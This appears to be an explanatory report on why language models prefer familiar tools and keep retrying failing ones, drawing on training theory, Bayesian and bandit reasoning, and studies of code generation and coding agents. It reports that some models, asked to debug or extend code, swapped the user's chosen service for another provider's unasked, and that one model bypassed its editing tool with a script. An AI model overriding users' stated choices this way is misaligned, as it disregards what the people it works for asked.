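# Overconfidence in frequently seen tools: why language models keep calling familiar tools that fail

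## How a language model chooses a tool, and what it means to trust one too much

Language models can act through tools, which are external functions, such as a search service or a code runner, that other software runs at the model's request. Models often favour the tools, names and interfaces that appeared most in their training data, and some keep calling a tool after it has returned errors. A common explanation for both behaviours is that a model that has seen a tool thousands of times trusts it more than the evidence warrants, and that exploring other tools or learning from feedback can correct the mistake.

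Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) whether it will rain in Lyon tomorrow. The agent can call two weather services. Thousands of public programs call one of them, while the other is new and its name doesn't appear in the model's training data. The agent calls the well-known service and gets back HTTP 500, the code for an internal server error. It retries the same request, gets the same error, and tries a third time, even though the new service would have answered at once.

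This may be misplaced trust, but an observer who sees only the three calls cannot tell whether the agent would have dropped the new service any sooner, or whether a fourth attempt would have worked.

### The tool-use loop

A model runs nothing itself. It writes text, and a harness, the software around the model, does the rest. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange with a weather tool as its example:

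1. The harness sends the model the user's question and a schema for each tool. The schema gives the tool's name, a description of its purpose and the parameters it accepts, such as a location and a unit of temperature.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments: `get_weather`, with Paris as the location.
3. The harness runs the code that belongs to that name.
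4. The harness appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model answers the user or writes another call, and the harness returns to step 3.

A model's context is all the text it reads before its next output, including the tool schemas. OpenAI's software inserts the schemas into the system message, the block of instructions ahead of the conversation, "in a syntax the model has been trained on". So even a tool that is new to the model is described in a familiar format.

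When a catalogue holds very many tools, a search step comes before the model's choice. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that retrieves a short list of tools relevant to the request and puts only their descriptions into the prompt. This search can leave out a little-known tool, and the model then has no chance to choose it.

The model receives the result of a failed tool call the same way it receives a successful one. Anthropic's instructions to developers, *Handle tool calls*, also use the example of the broken weather service, in which the harness returns a message that the service is unavailable (HTTP 500) and marks the result as an error. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude receives only the schema and the result, never the code behind a tool. It therefore cannot inspect the server to find out what went wrong.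 *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) calls the first request that contains a failed result the "decision step", because the model's next action depends on how it interprets that text.

Some errors never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, separates protocol errors, which the client software handles, from tool execution errors, which go back to the model. Its maintainers moved invalid arguments into the second group in *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, so that a model could read what was wrong with its call and correct it. A model that repeats a bad call may have received no useful description of the error.

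In an ordinary deployment, the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training) don't change during a task, so an error can affect the model's behaviour only through its context. After a failure, the harness adds to that context both the error, which is evidence against the tool, and the failed call, which is one more example of calling it.

### Where familiarity comes from

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text and code. Each time a program in the training data calls a popular weather service, training adjusts the model's weights to make the service's name and usual arguments slightly more likely in similar contexts. A model can thus learn a tool's name and how it is usually used without ever calling it.

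Supervised fine-tuning continues the training by having the model imitate a smaller set of examples, here conversations that contain good tool calls. A tool that is rare on the web can be very common in this set. If the set contains only successful calls, it doesn't show the model how to respond when a call fails.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself. A scoring procedure rewards good outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to them more probable. This can strengthen the model's existing habits, because tools it already calls often have more chances to be rewarded, while tools it never calls have none. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the field, divides the training methods into learning from demonstrations and learning from feedback, which correspond roughly to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement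 learning.

Model developers sometimes create this familiarity on purpose. Anthropic publishes standard schemas for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files. It calls them "trained-in" because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact schemas. It advises developers to use them instead of home-made equivalents, saying that Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors more gracefully. The page with this advice gives no figures. If the claim is right, though, familiarity can help a model handle failure as well as make it persist with a failing tool. A model would also have a good reason to try a familiar tool first, because it is more likely to call that tool correctly.

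All this training gives the model a tool prior, which is its probability of choosing each tool before it has seen any result in the current task. The prior depends partly on training frequency, meaning how often a tool, a name or a usage pattern occurred in the training data. It also depends on the wording of the schemas and their order in the list.

### The three-link explanation

In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on tools that never changed, then altered the tools' names and parameters on the server. Performance fell sharply. They gave the usual explanation, that fine-tuning had produced stereotypes and, with them, "extreme confidence in the tool usage provided in the prompt". To address this, they let models explore an environment in which the tools do change, and trained them on what the models learned by trial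 and error.

This reasoning rests on the claims that frequency in training influences which tool a model chooses, that the resulting preference survives contrary evidence, and that exploration or feedback weakens it. Each could be true without the others. The wording of the diagnosis also shows that the outdated usage appeared in the test prompts as well as in the fine-tuning data, so the models had two reasons to follow it.

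To show that frequency shapes choice, an experimenter has to change only the frequency. Counting how often models pick famous services is not enough, because famous services also tend to have clear names and good documentation, and many of them are better. Blankenstein and colleagues came closer to the required test by continuing the pre-training of one model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with the description of a single service. The model's choices among equivalent services then shifted towards that service, although frequency did not account for all of the bias the team found.

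A separate question is whether the preference survives contrary evidence, which can only be tested with tools that fail. A clean test would offer a familiar service and one with an invented name, make whichever the model calls fail with the same error text, and keep a working substitute available. If the model keeps calling the familiar service for longer, training frequency is a plausible cause. If it persists just as long with the invented one, the obvious candidate is context frequency, which is how often an action already occurs in the text the model is reading. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and every failed call adds another copy of itself, so a model could get stuck on a tool it had never seen before the task.

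Testing the claim about exploration and feedback requires an intervention and a fair comparison. Exploration means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them. The test should compare a model trained to explore with one that had the same amount of practice with unchanging tools, since practice alone may help. It should also include temporary errors, because an intervention that taught a model to abandon every tool at the first error would reduce repetition but make the agent worse. A successful intervention would not show what caused the repetition, since a reminder to try something else may work whether the cause was training or the context.

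Overconfident invocation, or trusting a tool too much, means calling it when the available evidence makes success less likely than the model's choice or stated confidence implies. The choice alone implies little, because a model might call the weather service a third time if it put the chance of success at 90 percent, but also if it put the chance at 20 percent and the alternative's at 10. A researcher therefore has to know how likely the alternative was to succeed, or else ask the model for a probability and compare it with how often such calls succeed. Bayesian reasoning, which weighs new results against prior expectations, offers a way to decide how many failures should outweigh a good record.

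### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

A model may prefer one working tool to another. Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as a systematic tendency to favour certain services for reasons unrelated to their relevance or utility, and too use weather services as an example. The bias can send users to a slow provider and take business from its competitors. No tool fails in their comparison, so it cannot show that a model disregards failure.

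An agent may also favour a tool because of what it learned by comparing it with others. In *TimeClaw*, a study of agents that analyse time series, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from tool-prior collapse, in which an agent commits itself to a few familiar tools that succeeded at the start and stops trying others before it has enough evidence to compare them.

Tool persistence means continuing to use the same tool after it has failed, with the same or different arguments. This is often sensible, as when a model searches again with better keywords, but it becomes a problem over a longer stretch. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) distinguishes local missteps, such as repeating a failed call without addressing its reported cause, from "detours", in which an agent keeps to an unproductive strategy over many steps despite feedback. Every call in a detour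 can be valid, in which case counting errors would not detect the problem.

Exact repetition is much narrower, since the agent must repeat a call that has just failed, with the same arguments. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini-3-Flash often do this in the next step after a call fails or returns an empty result. It measures the share of tasks with at least one repeated call, defined as the same tool with identical arguments. This is easy to compute, but it also counts justified retries, because the definition does not depend on what went wrong the first time.

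Finally, a model may call a tool when none is needed. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which every available tool is irrelevant to the request. Such calls may reflect too much trust in tools generally, but they don't involve a preference for a familiar tool or a response to failure.

Preferring a familiar tool and continuing to call a tool after it fails can occur separately. One model might always try a well-known weather service first but stop using it after the first error. Another might have no favourite and keep calling whichever service it happened to try first. Only the second model would get stuck, and how often the service appeared in training would not be the reason.

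### When calling again is right

What an agent should do after an error depends on the error. Woo and colleagues sort errors by the action they call for. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, whose test ToolMaze builds failures into tasks with known alternative routes, add the option of changing tools. Put together, the two schemes look like this:

| Failure | Example | Reasonable next action |
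|---|---|---|
| Transient | HTTP 503: the service is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the same call, if repetition is safe |
| Fixable | A file edit fails because a required argument is empty | Call again with the argument corrected |
| Permanent | HTTP 403: the service requires a permission that the agent lacks | Use another tool if one will do; otherwise stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the task |

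A transient failure is likely to clear by itself, so repeating the same call is the right response and not a sign of overconfidence. After a fixable failure, it is reasonable to keep using the tool but not to repeat the same call. Failures of the outdated tools in Chen and colleagues' experiments are fixable when the error message names the replacement. An agent that reads that `InitializeDatabase` has replaced `LoadDB` should still load the database, using the new name. Using the same tool again is plainly a mistake only after a permanent failure.

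Zhu and colleagues also distinguish explicit failures from implicit ones, in which a tool returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent that carries on after such an answer has failed to check the output, even though it ignored no error message. This is also a kind of excessive trust, but counting repeated calls cannot detect it.

The simple rule about transient failures is harder to apply when repeating a call could do harm. Repeating a weather request is harmless, but repeating a payment request may send the money twice, and after a timeout the agent can't tell whether the first request went through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry after a timeout only if there is proof that the first call never ran, or if the service guarantees protection through an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and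 avoid acting on it twice. An agent that retries without either may be right that the tool will work but reckless about side effects.

So the number of retries is hard to interpret without knowing which failures they followed. Two agents might each meet 100 failures and repeat the call after 40 of them. One agent's retries would be reasonable if they all followed brief outages of a read-only service, while the other's would be mistakes if they all followed refusals of permission. The HTTP 500 in the weather example falls between these cases because the code does not indicate how long the fault will last. One retry is easy to justify, but another is harder to justify after the third identical error if an untried service is available.

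Models also make the opposite mistake of giving up too soon. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in a large set of interdependent tools, found that they often treated recoverable glitches as final when they should have retried or found a workaround. Woo and colleagues measured a similar failing in six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. When a tool's result contained a transient error and the models had no further guidance, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did.

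## What theory predicts about frequent tools and repeated failure

### Why next-token training creates a tool prior

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

Suppose that 100 programs in the training data start in the same way and then request a weather forecast. Ninety call a well-known service and ten call another. If the model gives the well-known service a probability of p, its average loss at this point is:

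loss = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. It is lowest at p = 0.9, the service's share of the data. With any number of services, the loss is lowest when each one's probability equals its share. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for giving a popular tool either more or less probability than its share of the data.

The formula does not include whether a call worked, so the loss would be the same if 30 of the 90 programs crashed when run. An experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) illustrates this with small models trained on a mixture of true answers and consistently false ones. The models had almost no preference when the two were equally common, but they preferred the false answer in 90.4 percent of test pairs when 80 percent of the training answers were false.

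Real training doesn't reach the minimum for every context, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect pre-trained models to often be well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies. If training could reduce the loss by scaling the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold up or down together, it would still have an easy improvement to make. After that improvement, the total probability of those outputs roughly matches their share of the data. Reinforcement learning can move models away from this calibration. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated about which service a programmer will call may have no information about whether that service is working today.

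How often a tool is called also depends on how the software picks an output from the model's probabilities. If it draws at random according to those probabilities, a service with a probability of 0.6 gets about 60 percent of the calls. If it always takes the most probable option, that service gets every call, even if it had only a modest majority in the data.

A tool's share in similar contexts matters more than its total number of appearances. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that the link between a word's overall frequency and the probability a model gives it is weaker in larger models and, after an early peak, weakens with further training. This fits the cross-entropy argument, since a better predictor makes more use of the context. When a user asks for a currency conversion, the fame of a weather service should make the model only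 slightly more likely to call it.

### What the training data leave out

The same argument applies to contexts that contain an error. Training pushes the model's probability of retrying towards the share of authors who retried after a similar error. If most of them changed services after two failures, the model would learn to do so too. Cross-entropy training should therefore teach the model to imitate these authors rather than to retry regardless of the error, and the result depends on how many failures the data contain and what people did next.

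Published code contains few such episodes. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, describe a software repository as the final state of a long process, with the trial-and-error debugging left out. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) similarly notes that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, show which files a developer changed but not how test results led to the changes. Bug reports and forum posts do discuss errors, but they look little like an agent's log of calls and results.

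Fine-tuning sets often leave out failures on purpose. For *TOUCAN* (2025), a set of 1.5 million agent runs, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues tested the tools on 871 servers and kept 495, dropping those whose tools returned errors or malfunctioned. They then removed runs in which a tool response had failed. *WebShaper* (2025), a set of 5,000 web-search runs, also excludes runs with tool-call errors.

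A more common filter keeps every run that ends well, including those with errors along the way. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) note in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that this filter still removes about 61 percent of the runs in SWE-smith, a large collection of programming tasks attempted by agents. The runs that remain may teach little about recovery. Of the 34,772 candidate runs that passed the checks in *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 10.0 percent contained a usable example of a decision after a real error.

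Filtering out failed runs gives the model some indirect information about reliability. Suppose agents call two tools in 100 runs each, and one fails in 10 runs and the other in 50. If the developer deletes every run with a failure, 90 examples of the better tool remain and 50 of the worse one, so the better tool's share rises from 50 to 64 percent. The model's prior then favours the more reliable tool, which is useful even though the training data contains no failures.

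Putting failed runs back into the training data would teach the model to imitate their mistakes. To avoid this, Slinko and colleagues had a second model mark the harmful steps, which stayed in the context but did not count towards the loss. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 failed runs solved 28.5 percent of a set of real software problems when it learned to imitate every step, and 29.7 percent when the harmful steps did not count. The gain is small, and the test did not measure whether the model stopped using failing tools sooner. Failures are often, but not always, missing from training data. Some developers now include them deliberately, as *daVinci-Dev* does with 3.1 billion tokens of unfiltered runs.

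### Early evidence that frequency matters

Researchers showed that training frequency affects accuracy before tool-using agents were common. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in GPT-J-6B's training data, then gave the model arithmetic problems. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy at multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, at which the model was much better overall.

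Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that BLOOM-176B's accuracy on factual questions rose from 25 percent to above 55 percent as the number of relevant training documents rose from 10 to 10,000. This correlation could arise because questions about rare facts are harder, so they also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that having more of them in training improves accuracy.

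The effect is smaller in later models but still present. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers, but was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes how larger models still fail on rare knowledge.

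These studies measured whether models answered correctly, not which of several tools they chose or how they reacted to errors. The results support the idea that a model may call a familiar tool more competently, but they are not evidence that it trusts the tool too much.

### How an ideal agent would respond to failure

An ideal agent would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains probability when the result was more likely under it than under its rivals. How quickly the agent gives up on a familiar tool depends on which hypotheses it considers. The numbers in the following example are made up and do not describe any real service or model.

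Suppose the familiar weather service has a good record, while the alternative works half the time. The agent might assume that the familiar service has a fixed success rate that it doesn't know exactly, and describe its beliefs about that rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(90,10) is roughly what it would believe after seeing 90 successes and 10 failures, and its expected success rate is 90/100. Each new failure adds one to the second number, so after n failures in a row the expected rate is 90/(100+n). This stays above the alternative's rate of one half until the 80th failure.

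Suppose the agent also allows for an outage. It gives a 5 percent chance that the service is down, in which case every call fails, and assumes that a working service fails on 10 percent of calls. The odds that the service is down start at 1 to 19. Each failure multiplies those odds by ten, because a failure is ten times as likely when the service is down as when it is working.

| Failures in a row | Expected success of the next call, fixed rate | Chance that the service is down | Expected success of the next call, allowing for an outage |
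|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| 1 | 89% | 34% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 14% |
| 3 | 87% | 98% | 2% |

An agent that allows for an outage should retry after the first failure, because the tool's estimated chance of success is still 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for the alternative. It should switch after the second failure. An agent that doesn't allow for outages starts with similar expectations but makes 80 failed calls before the alternative looks as good.

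Making the agent more optimistic about outages has little effect on when it should switch tools. If it puts the initial chance of an outage at 1 percent, it should still switch after the second failure, and at 0.1 percent it should switch after the third. The amount of past evidence matters much more under the fixed-rate assumption. Beta(9,1) and Beta(900,100) both give an expected success rate of 90 percent, but the first falls to one half after 8 failures and the second only after 800. The second case corresponds to the claim that a model trusts a tool because it has seen it thousands of times. However, a thousand programs that call a service are not a thousand recorded successes, so an ideal agent would not treat training frequency as a track record of that size.

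The fixed-rate calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Three identical errors within a few seconds probably have one cause, and the agent should expect that cause to affect the next call too. The wording of an error can be more informative than the number of failures. If a broken service always returns a particular message and a working one returns it once in 1,000 calls, a single occurrence raises the probability that the service is broken from 5 to 98 percent, as much as three ordinary failures do.

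Outages also end, so returning to a failed tool after a pause can be reasonable even when an immediate retry is not. Suppose that half of them clear within a minute and that new ones are rare enough to ignore. An agent that has seen two failures and then waits a minute can lower its estimated probability that the service is down from 84 to 42 percent. The next call then has about a 52 percent chance of success, slightly better than the alternative.

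A strong prior can therefore be reasonable. A service that has worked 90 times out of 100 should be the first choice, and one failure may not be enough to change that. The model errs when it fails to consider that the tool may have changed or broken. Chen and colleagues' renamed tools are an example, because the old names were no longer valid, however often they had worked before.

### Exploration and the upper-confidence-bound rule

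After two failures in this example, the alternative already has the better expected result, so switching to it is exploitation and doesn't require any exploration. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence. Exploration can mean accepting a worse expected result now to gain knowledge that may help later.

The value of trying a new tool depends on how often the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a familiar service answers 80 percent of requests, and a new one either always works or never does, with equal odds. Trying the new service lowers the expected success rate on the current request by 30 percentage points. But there is a 50 percent chance that it works, which would raise the success rate on every later request by 20 points, so the average gain is 10 points per later request. The trial increases the expected number of successes if more than three requests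 follow. An agent that answers one question and keeps no memory of it doesn't have this reason to experiment.

Theorists study this trade-off through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. One well-known solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average result. In its basic form, the agent tries every tool once and then always calls the one with the highest score:

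score = observed success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of calls so far and n is the number of calls to that tool. The bonus shrinks as the agent calls the tool and grows slowly while the agent calls others. If the familiar service has succeeded on 90 of 100 calls and the new one on 5 of 10, their scores are about 1.21 and 1.47. UCB picks the new service despite its lower success rate, because ten calls are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If the new service keeps working half the time, UCB returns to the familiar one after about ten more calls.

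For tools with fixed success rates, UCB comes with a strong guarantee: the expected loss from choosing worse tools grows only with the logarithm of the number of calls. The guarantee does not cover a tool that suddenly breaks. Suppose that the familiar service has succeeded on 90 of 100 calls and the alternative on 50 of 100, and the familiar service then goes down for good. UCB would call it 59 more times before switching, because the old successes still count in full. Versions for changing conditions give old results less weight or discard them. Exploration therefore helps an agent find out about neglected tools, but it is a poor substitute for noticing that a known one has stopped working. (The tree search in Chen and colleagues' training method, described later, uses a related formula that includes the model's prior.)

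### What theory leaves to experiment

A language model may not update in either of the ways in the example. It is trained to predict what an author would write next, which can differ from what an ideal agent would do. After three identical failed calls, a good prediction would be a fourth, because the author evidently tends to repeat failed calls.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) use bandit experiments to examine how models learn from results in their context. The first paper uses UCB as its benchmark. For failing tools, the most direct measurement is the model's probability of calling the same tool again after each successive error. That probability should barely fall if the model assumes a fixed success rate, drop sharply by the second or third error if it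 allows for an outage, and rise if it is mainly continuing the pattern in its context.

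## Observation of generated code and deployed coding agents

When a language model writes a program, it chooses a programming language, libraries (packages of ready-made code) to import, and online services to call. These choices resemble an agent's choice of tools. Researchers can collect thousands of them and compare them with how popular the options are. The options they study nearly always work, so the results show what models prefer rather than how they respond to failure.

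### Libraries and programming languages

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested which libraries models choose when left free. They gave eight models 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solutions. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released between 2022 and 2024. Each prompt told the model to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python.

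The eight models made very similar choices, and all relied most on NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, three long-established libraries for numerical work, data tables and charts. More than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads each in July 2025, but no model used more than 39. In 35 to 45 percent of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. A reference solution is only one way to solve a task, so these imports were not necessarily mistakes. The instruction to import something may have encouraged these imports, but the two models the team retested without it showed similar preferences.

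The models favored older libraries over newer ones. They used pandas in 58 percent of tasks and never used Polars, a younger library with similar functions whose following on GitHub was growing twice as fast. When asked for initial code for a web server, they used Flask (released in 2010) in 88 percent of answers and FastAPI (2018) in 9 percent.

The models' preference for Python was even stronger. On six sets of programming problems that didn't specify a language, they used Python for 90 to 97 percent of tasks. Twist and colleagues also described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react with minimal delay, and collected 100 answers per project from each model. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most used in eight. No model used Rust, a fast language that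 the team considered well suited to several of the projects. The prompts asked only for initial code, so some users might still want a quick first version in Python.

### Cloud services

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, looked for the same kind of preference in how models choose online service providers. They asked seven models to write programs for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, using prompts that named no provider. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. The median was 0.80. For speech recognition, 98.6 percent of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's services.

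A high index does not show that a model trusts a provider too much, because good developers might also agree on one service, so the comparison with market shares is more informative. Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure had 23 percent, according to one market report. Amazon's services appeared in more than 30 percent of the programs that the models wrote for cloud hosting, but Azure appeared in only 2 percent. A model that followed the market would have used Azure far more often, although market share is an imperfect guide to public code because a provider's customers may keep most of their programs private.

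Zhang and colleagues also gave the models existing programs to debug, translate or extend. In 2 percent of these responses, the model replaced the user's service with another provider's without being asked. For example, when asked to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition package, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote it to use a paid Google service. Such replacements are closer to overriding evidence than free choices are, because the existing code indicates what the user wants. But they did not follow the pattern of the models' free choices, so a fixed set of favourites does not explain them well.

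Instructions strongly affected how often the models replaced the named service. On a smaller set that deliberately included many prompts known to trigger these replacements, the models made them in about 30 percent of cases. Telling the models to keep the named service reduced this to about 10 percent, while asking them to answer fairly and objectively raised it to about 44 percent.

### Rare and outdated interfaces

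A model may also avoid a little-known service because it doesn't know how to call it. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python programs that each stop just before a call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. A comment describes what the call should do, and the model's answer counts as valid if it uses the right function in the cloud service's API with arguments that the function accepts.

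The team counted how often each API occurred in The Stack v2, a large open collection of code. An API with at most 10 occurrences counted as low-frequency, and one with more than 100 as high-frequency. Four of the 12 models illustrate the result:

| Model | Valid calls, high-frequency APIs | Medium-frequency | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
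| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

Across all 12 models, the rates ranged from 79 to 94 percent for high-frequency APIs and from 4 to 39 percent for low-frequency ones. The API frequency counts come from the actual training data for the StarCoder2 models but are an estimate for GPT-4o. Rare APIs may also be newer or harder to use, although the team chose APIs of varied complexity within each group to limit this problem.

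Much of the gap came from missing information. Adding the correct API's name and arguments to the prompt raised StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls from 42 to 87 percent across all tasks. An agent normally receives this information in a tool's schema, so rarity should hurt an agent's tool calls less than it hurts API calls that a model writes from memory.

Irrelevant documentation, however, made the same model less accurate. When a search step supplied the right page only half the time, the share of its calls to high-frequency APIs that were valid fell from 84 to 67 percent. The model could already make many of these calls correctly, but it made errors when its context contained unhelpful text. This is the opposite of relying too heavily on training.

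Later evidence on popularity and competence is mixed. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used prompts that specified a software framework and found that success was strongly skewed towards a few dominant frameworks. But *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared pairs of competing libraries and found that models were better at using the more popular library in only 57 percent of pairs. It measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The results are compatible if frequency matters most when examples are very scarce, and matters less when both libraries appear thousands of times.

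Deprecated functions provide another test of frequency. When library developers deprecate a function, they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 deprecated Python functions and their replacements. They found 9,022 pieces of code in open repositories that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the relevant call and had seven models write the next line.

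Among the answers that used either version, 25 to 37 percent used the deprecated one, depending on the model. This is close to the deprecated functions' 32 percent share of the collected code, but the agreement largely reflects the test prompts, which had the same mix. The models chose the deprecated function in 70 to 90 percent of these answers when the prompt contained code from an outdated program, and in 9 to 18 percent when it contained up-to-date code.

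The surrounding code therefore mattered much more than how common each version was overall, as the cross-entropy argument predicts. In one prompt, for example, the code checked that the installed version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was recent enough to contain the new function. The models did worse when the old and new versions appeared in similar code. For PyTorch, where several functions had moved to a new location but otherwise worked as before, the models chose the outdated version about 50 to 70 percent of the time.

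These figures cover only the 9 to 23 percent of answers that used either version. The models may also have seen some of the same public programs in training, which would make the original call easier to reproduce. And a deprecated function often still works, so choosing it is not the same as persisting after an error. Chen and colleagues' renamed tools are a more direct test of such persistence.

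### What deployed agents choose

Coding agents usually work inside an existing project, which gives them much more context than a short prompt does. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 proposed code changes by five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the few dozen in the experiments with models alone.

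Only 1.3 percent of the changes added a new library to a project's dependencies, so in most cases the agents were probably using libraries that the project's developers had already chosen. The variety therefore probably came from the 1,832 projects rather than from the models, and it does not mean that putting a model in an agent removes its preferences.

Data on programming languages are also weak evidence of what an agent would choose, because users may have picked the languages themselves. In *AgentPack* (2025), a collection of code changes made with agents, TypeScript was the most common language for Claude Code and Cursor, and Python was for Codex. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that Rust was far more common than Java in new projects, and suggested that Rust suits agents because its automatic checks give them detailed feedback.

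Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, came closer to observing an agent's own choices. They gave Claude Code four small starter projects and made open-ended requests such as "add user authentication", without naming any products. They ran each request three times with each of three Claude models and identified a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

GitHub Actions made up 94 percent of the agent's choices for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe made up 91 percent for payments. But the agent rarely or never chose several other well-known tools. Redux, long a standard way to manage data in web applications, was never the main choice, though 23 responses mentioned it. Jest, an established testing tool, got 4 percent of the choices in its category, compared with 59 percent for the newer Vitest.

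The models' choices also differed. To connect one of the projects to a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose the newer Drizzle. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to more recent training data. But they also write that the three models share the same base training data, and their later survey lists August 2025 as the cut-off date for all three, so differences in later training are at least as plausible a cause. The sample was small, with about 15 answers per model.

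That later survey, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, gave the same requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 21 percent of its choices, compared with 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5. When it needed a cache, a temporary store that speeds up repeated requests, it built one in 16 of 28 cases. Each time, it named Redis, the best-known cache product, as a possible later replacement. So it was familiar with Redis and had a reason not to use it yet. Amplifying sells similar tests to software vendors, and its figures cover only one company's models in a few small projects.

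### Models that learn with their own harness

OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains its models with particular tools. In *How I think about Codex*, Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, who writes that the company trains its Codex models "in the presence of the harness" and that they learn to use tools and check their work as part of this training.

According to OpenAI's prompting guide for these models, the company trained its Codex model mainly with a terminal tool, through which the model types commands as a programmer would. Developers can offer separate tools for particular commands instead, but the guide recommends keeping their names, arguments and outputs as close as possible to those of the original commands. It also advises making the results of a new kind of search look different from those of `rg`, a common text-search command, to keep the model from "collapsing into old habits".

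Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, adapted its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When the model had trouble with an edit, it sometimes wrote the file with a short Python script instead of Cursor's editing tool. Cursor changed the names and descriptions of its tools to resemble terminal commands such as `rg`, and told the model to prefer a dedicated tool where one existed. Cursor also found that the model rarely used a tool for reading code warnings until the prompt explained when to call it.

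These are company reports without controlled comparisons. Cursor gives no figures for the effect of the new names, and it added instructions in the same update. OpenAI also reports that it stopped a model from running git, a program that tracks changes to code, through the terminal. It added a dedicated git tool and an instruction to use only that tool, and the instruction alone might have been enough. Still, the reports suggest that developers can often override a habit learned in training with a sentence in the prompt.

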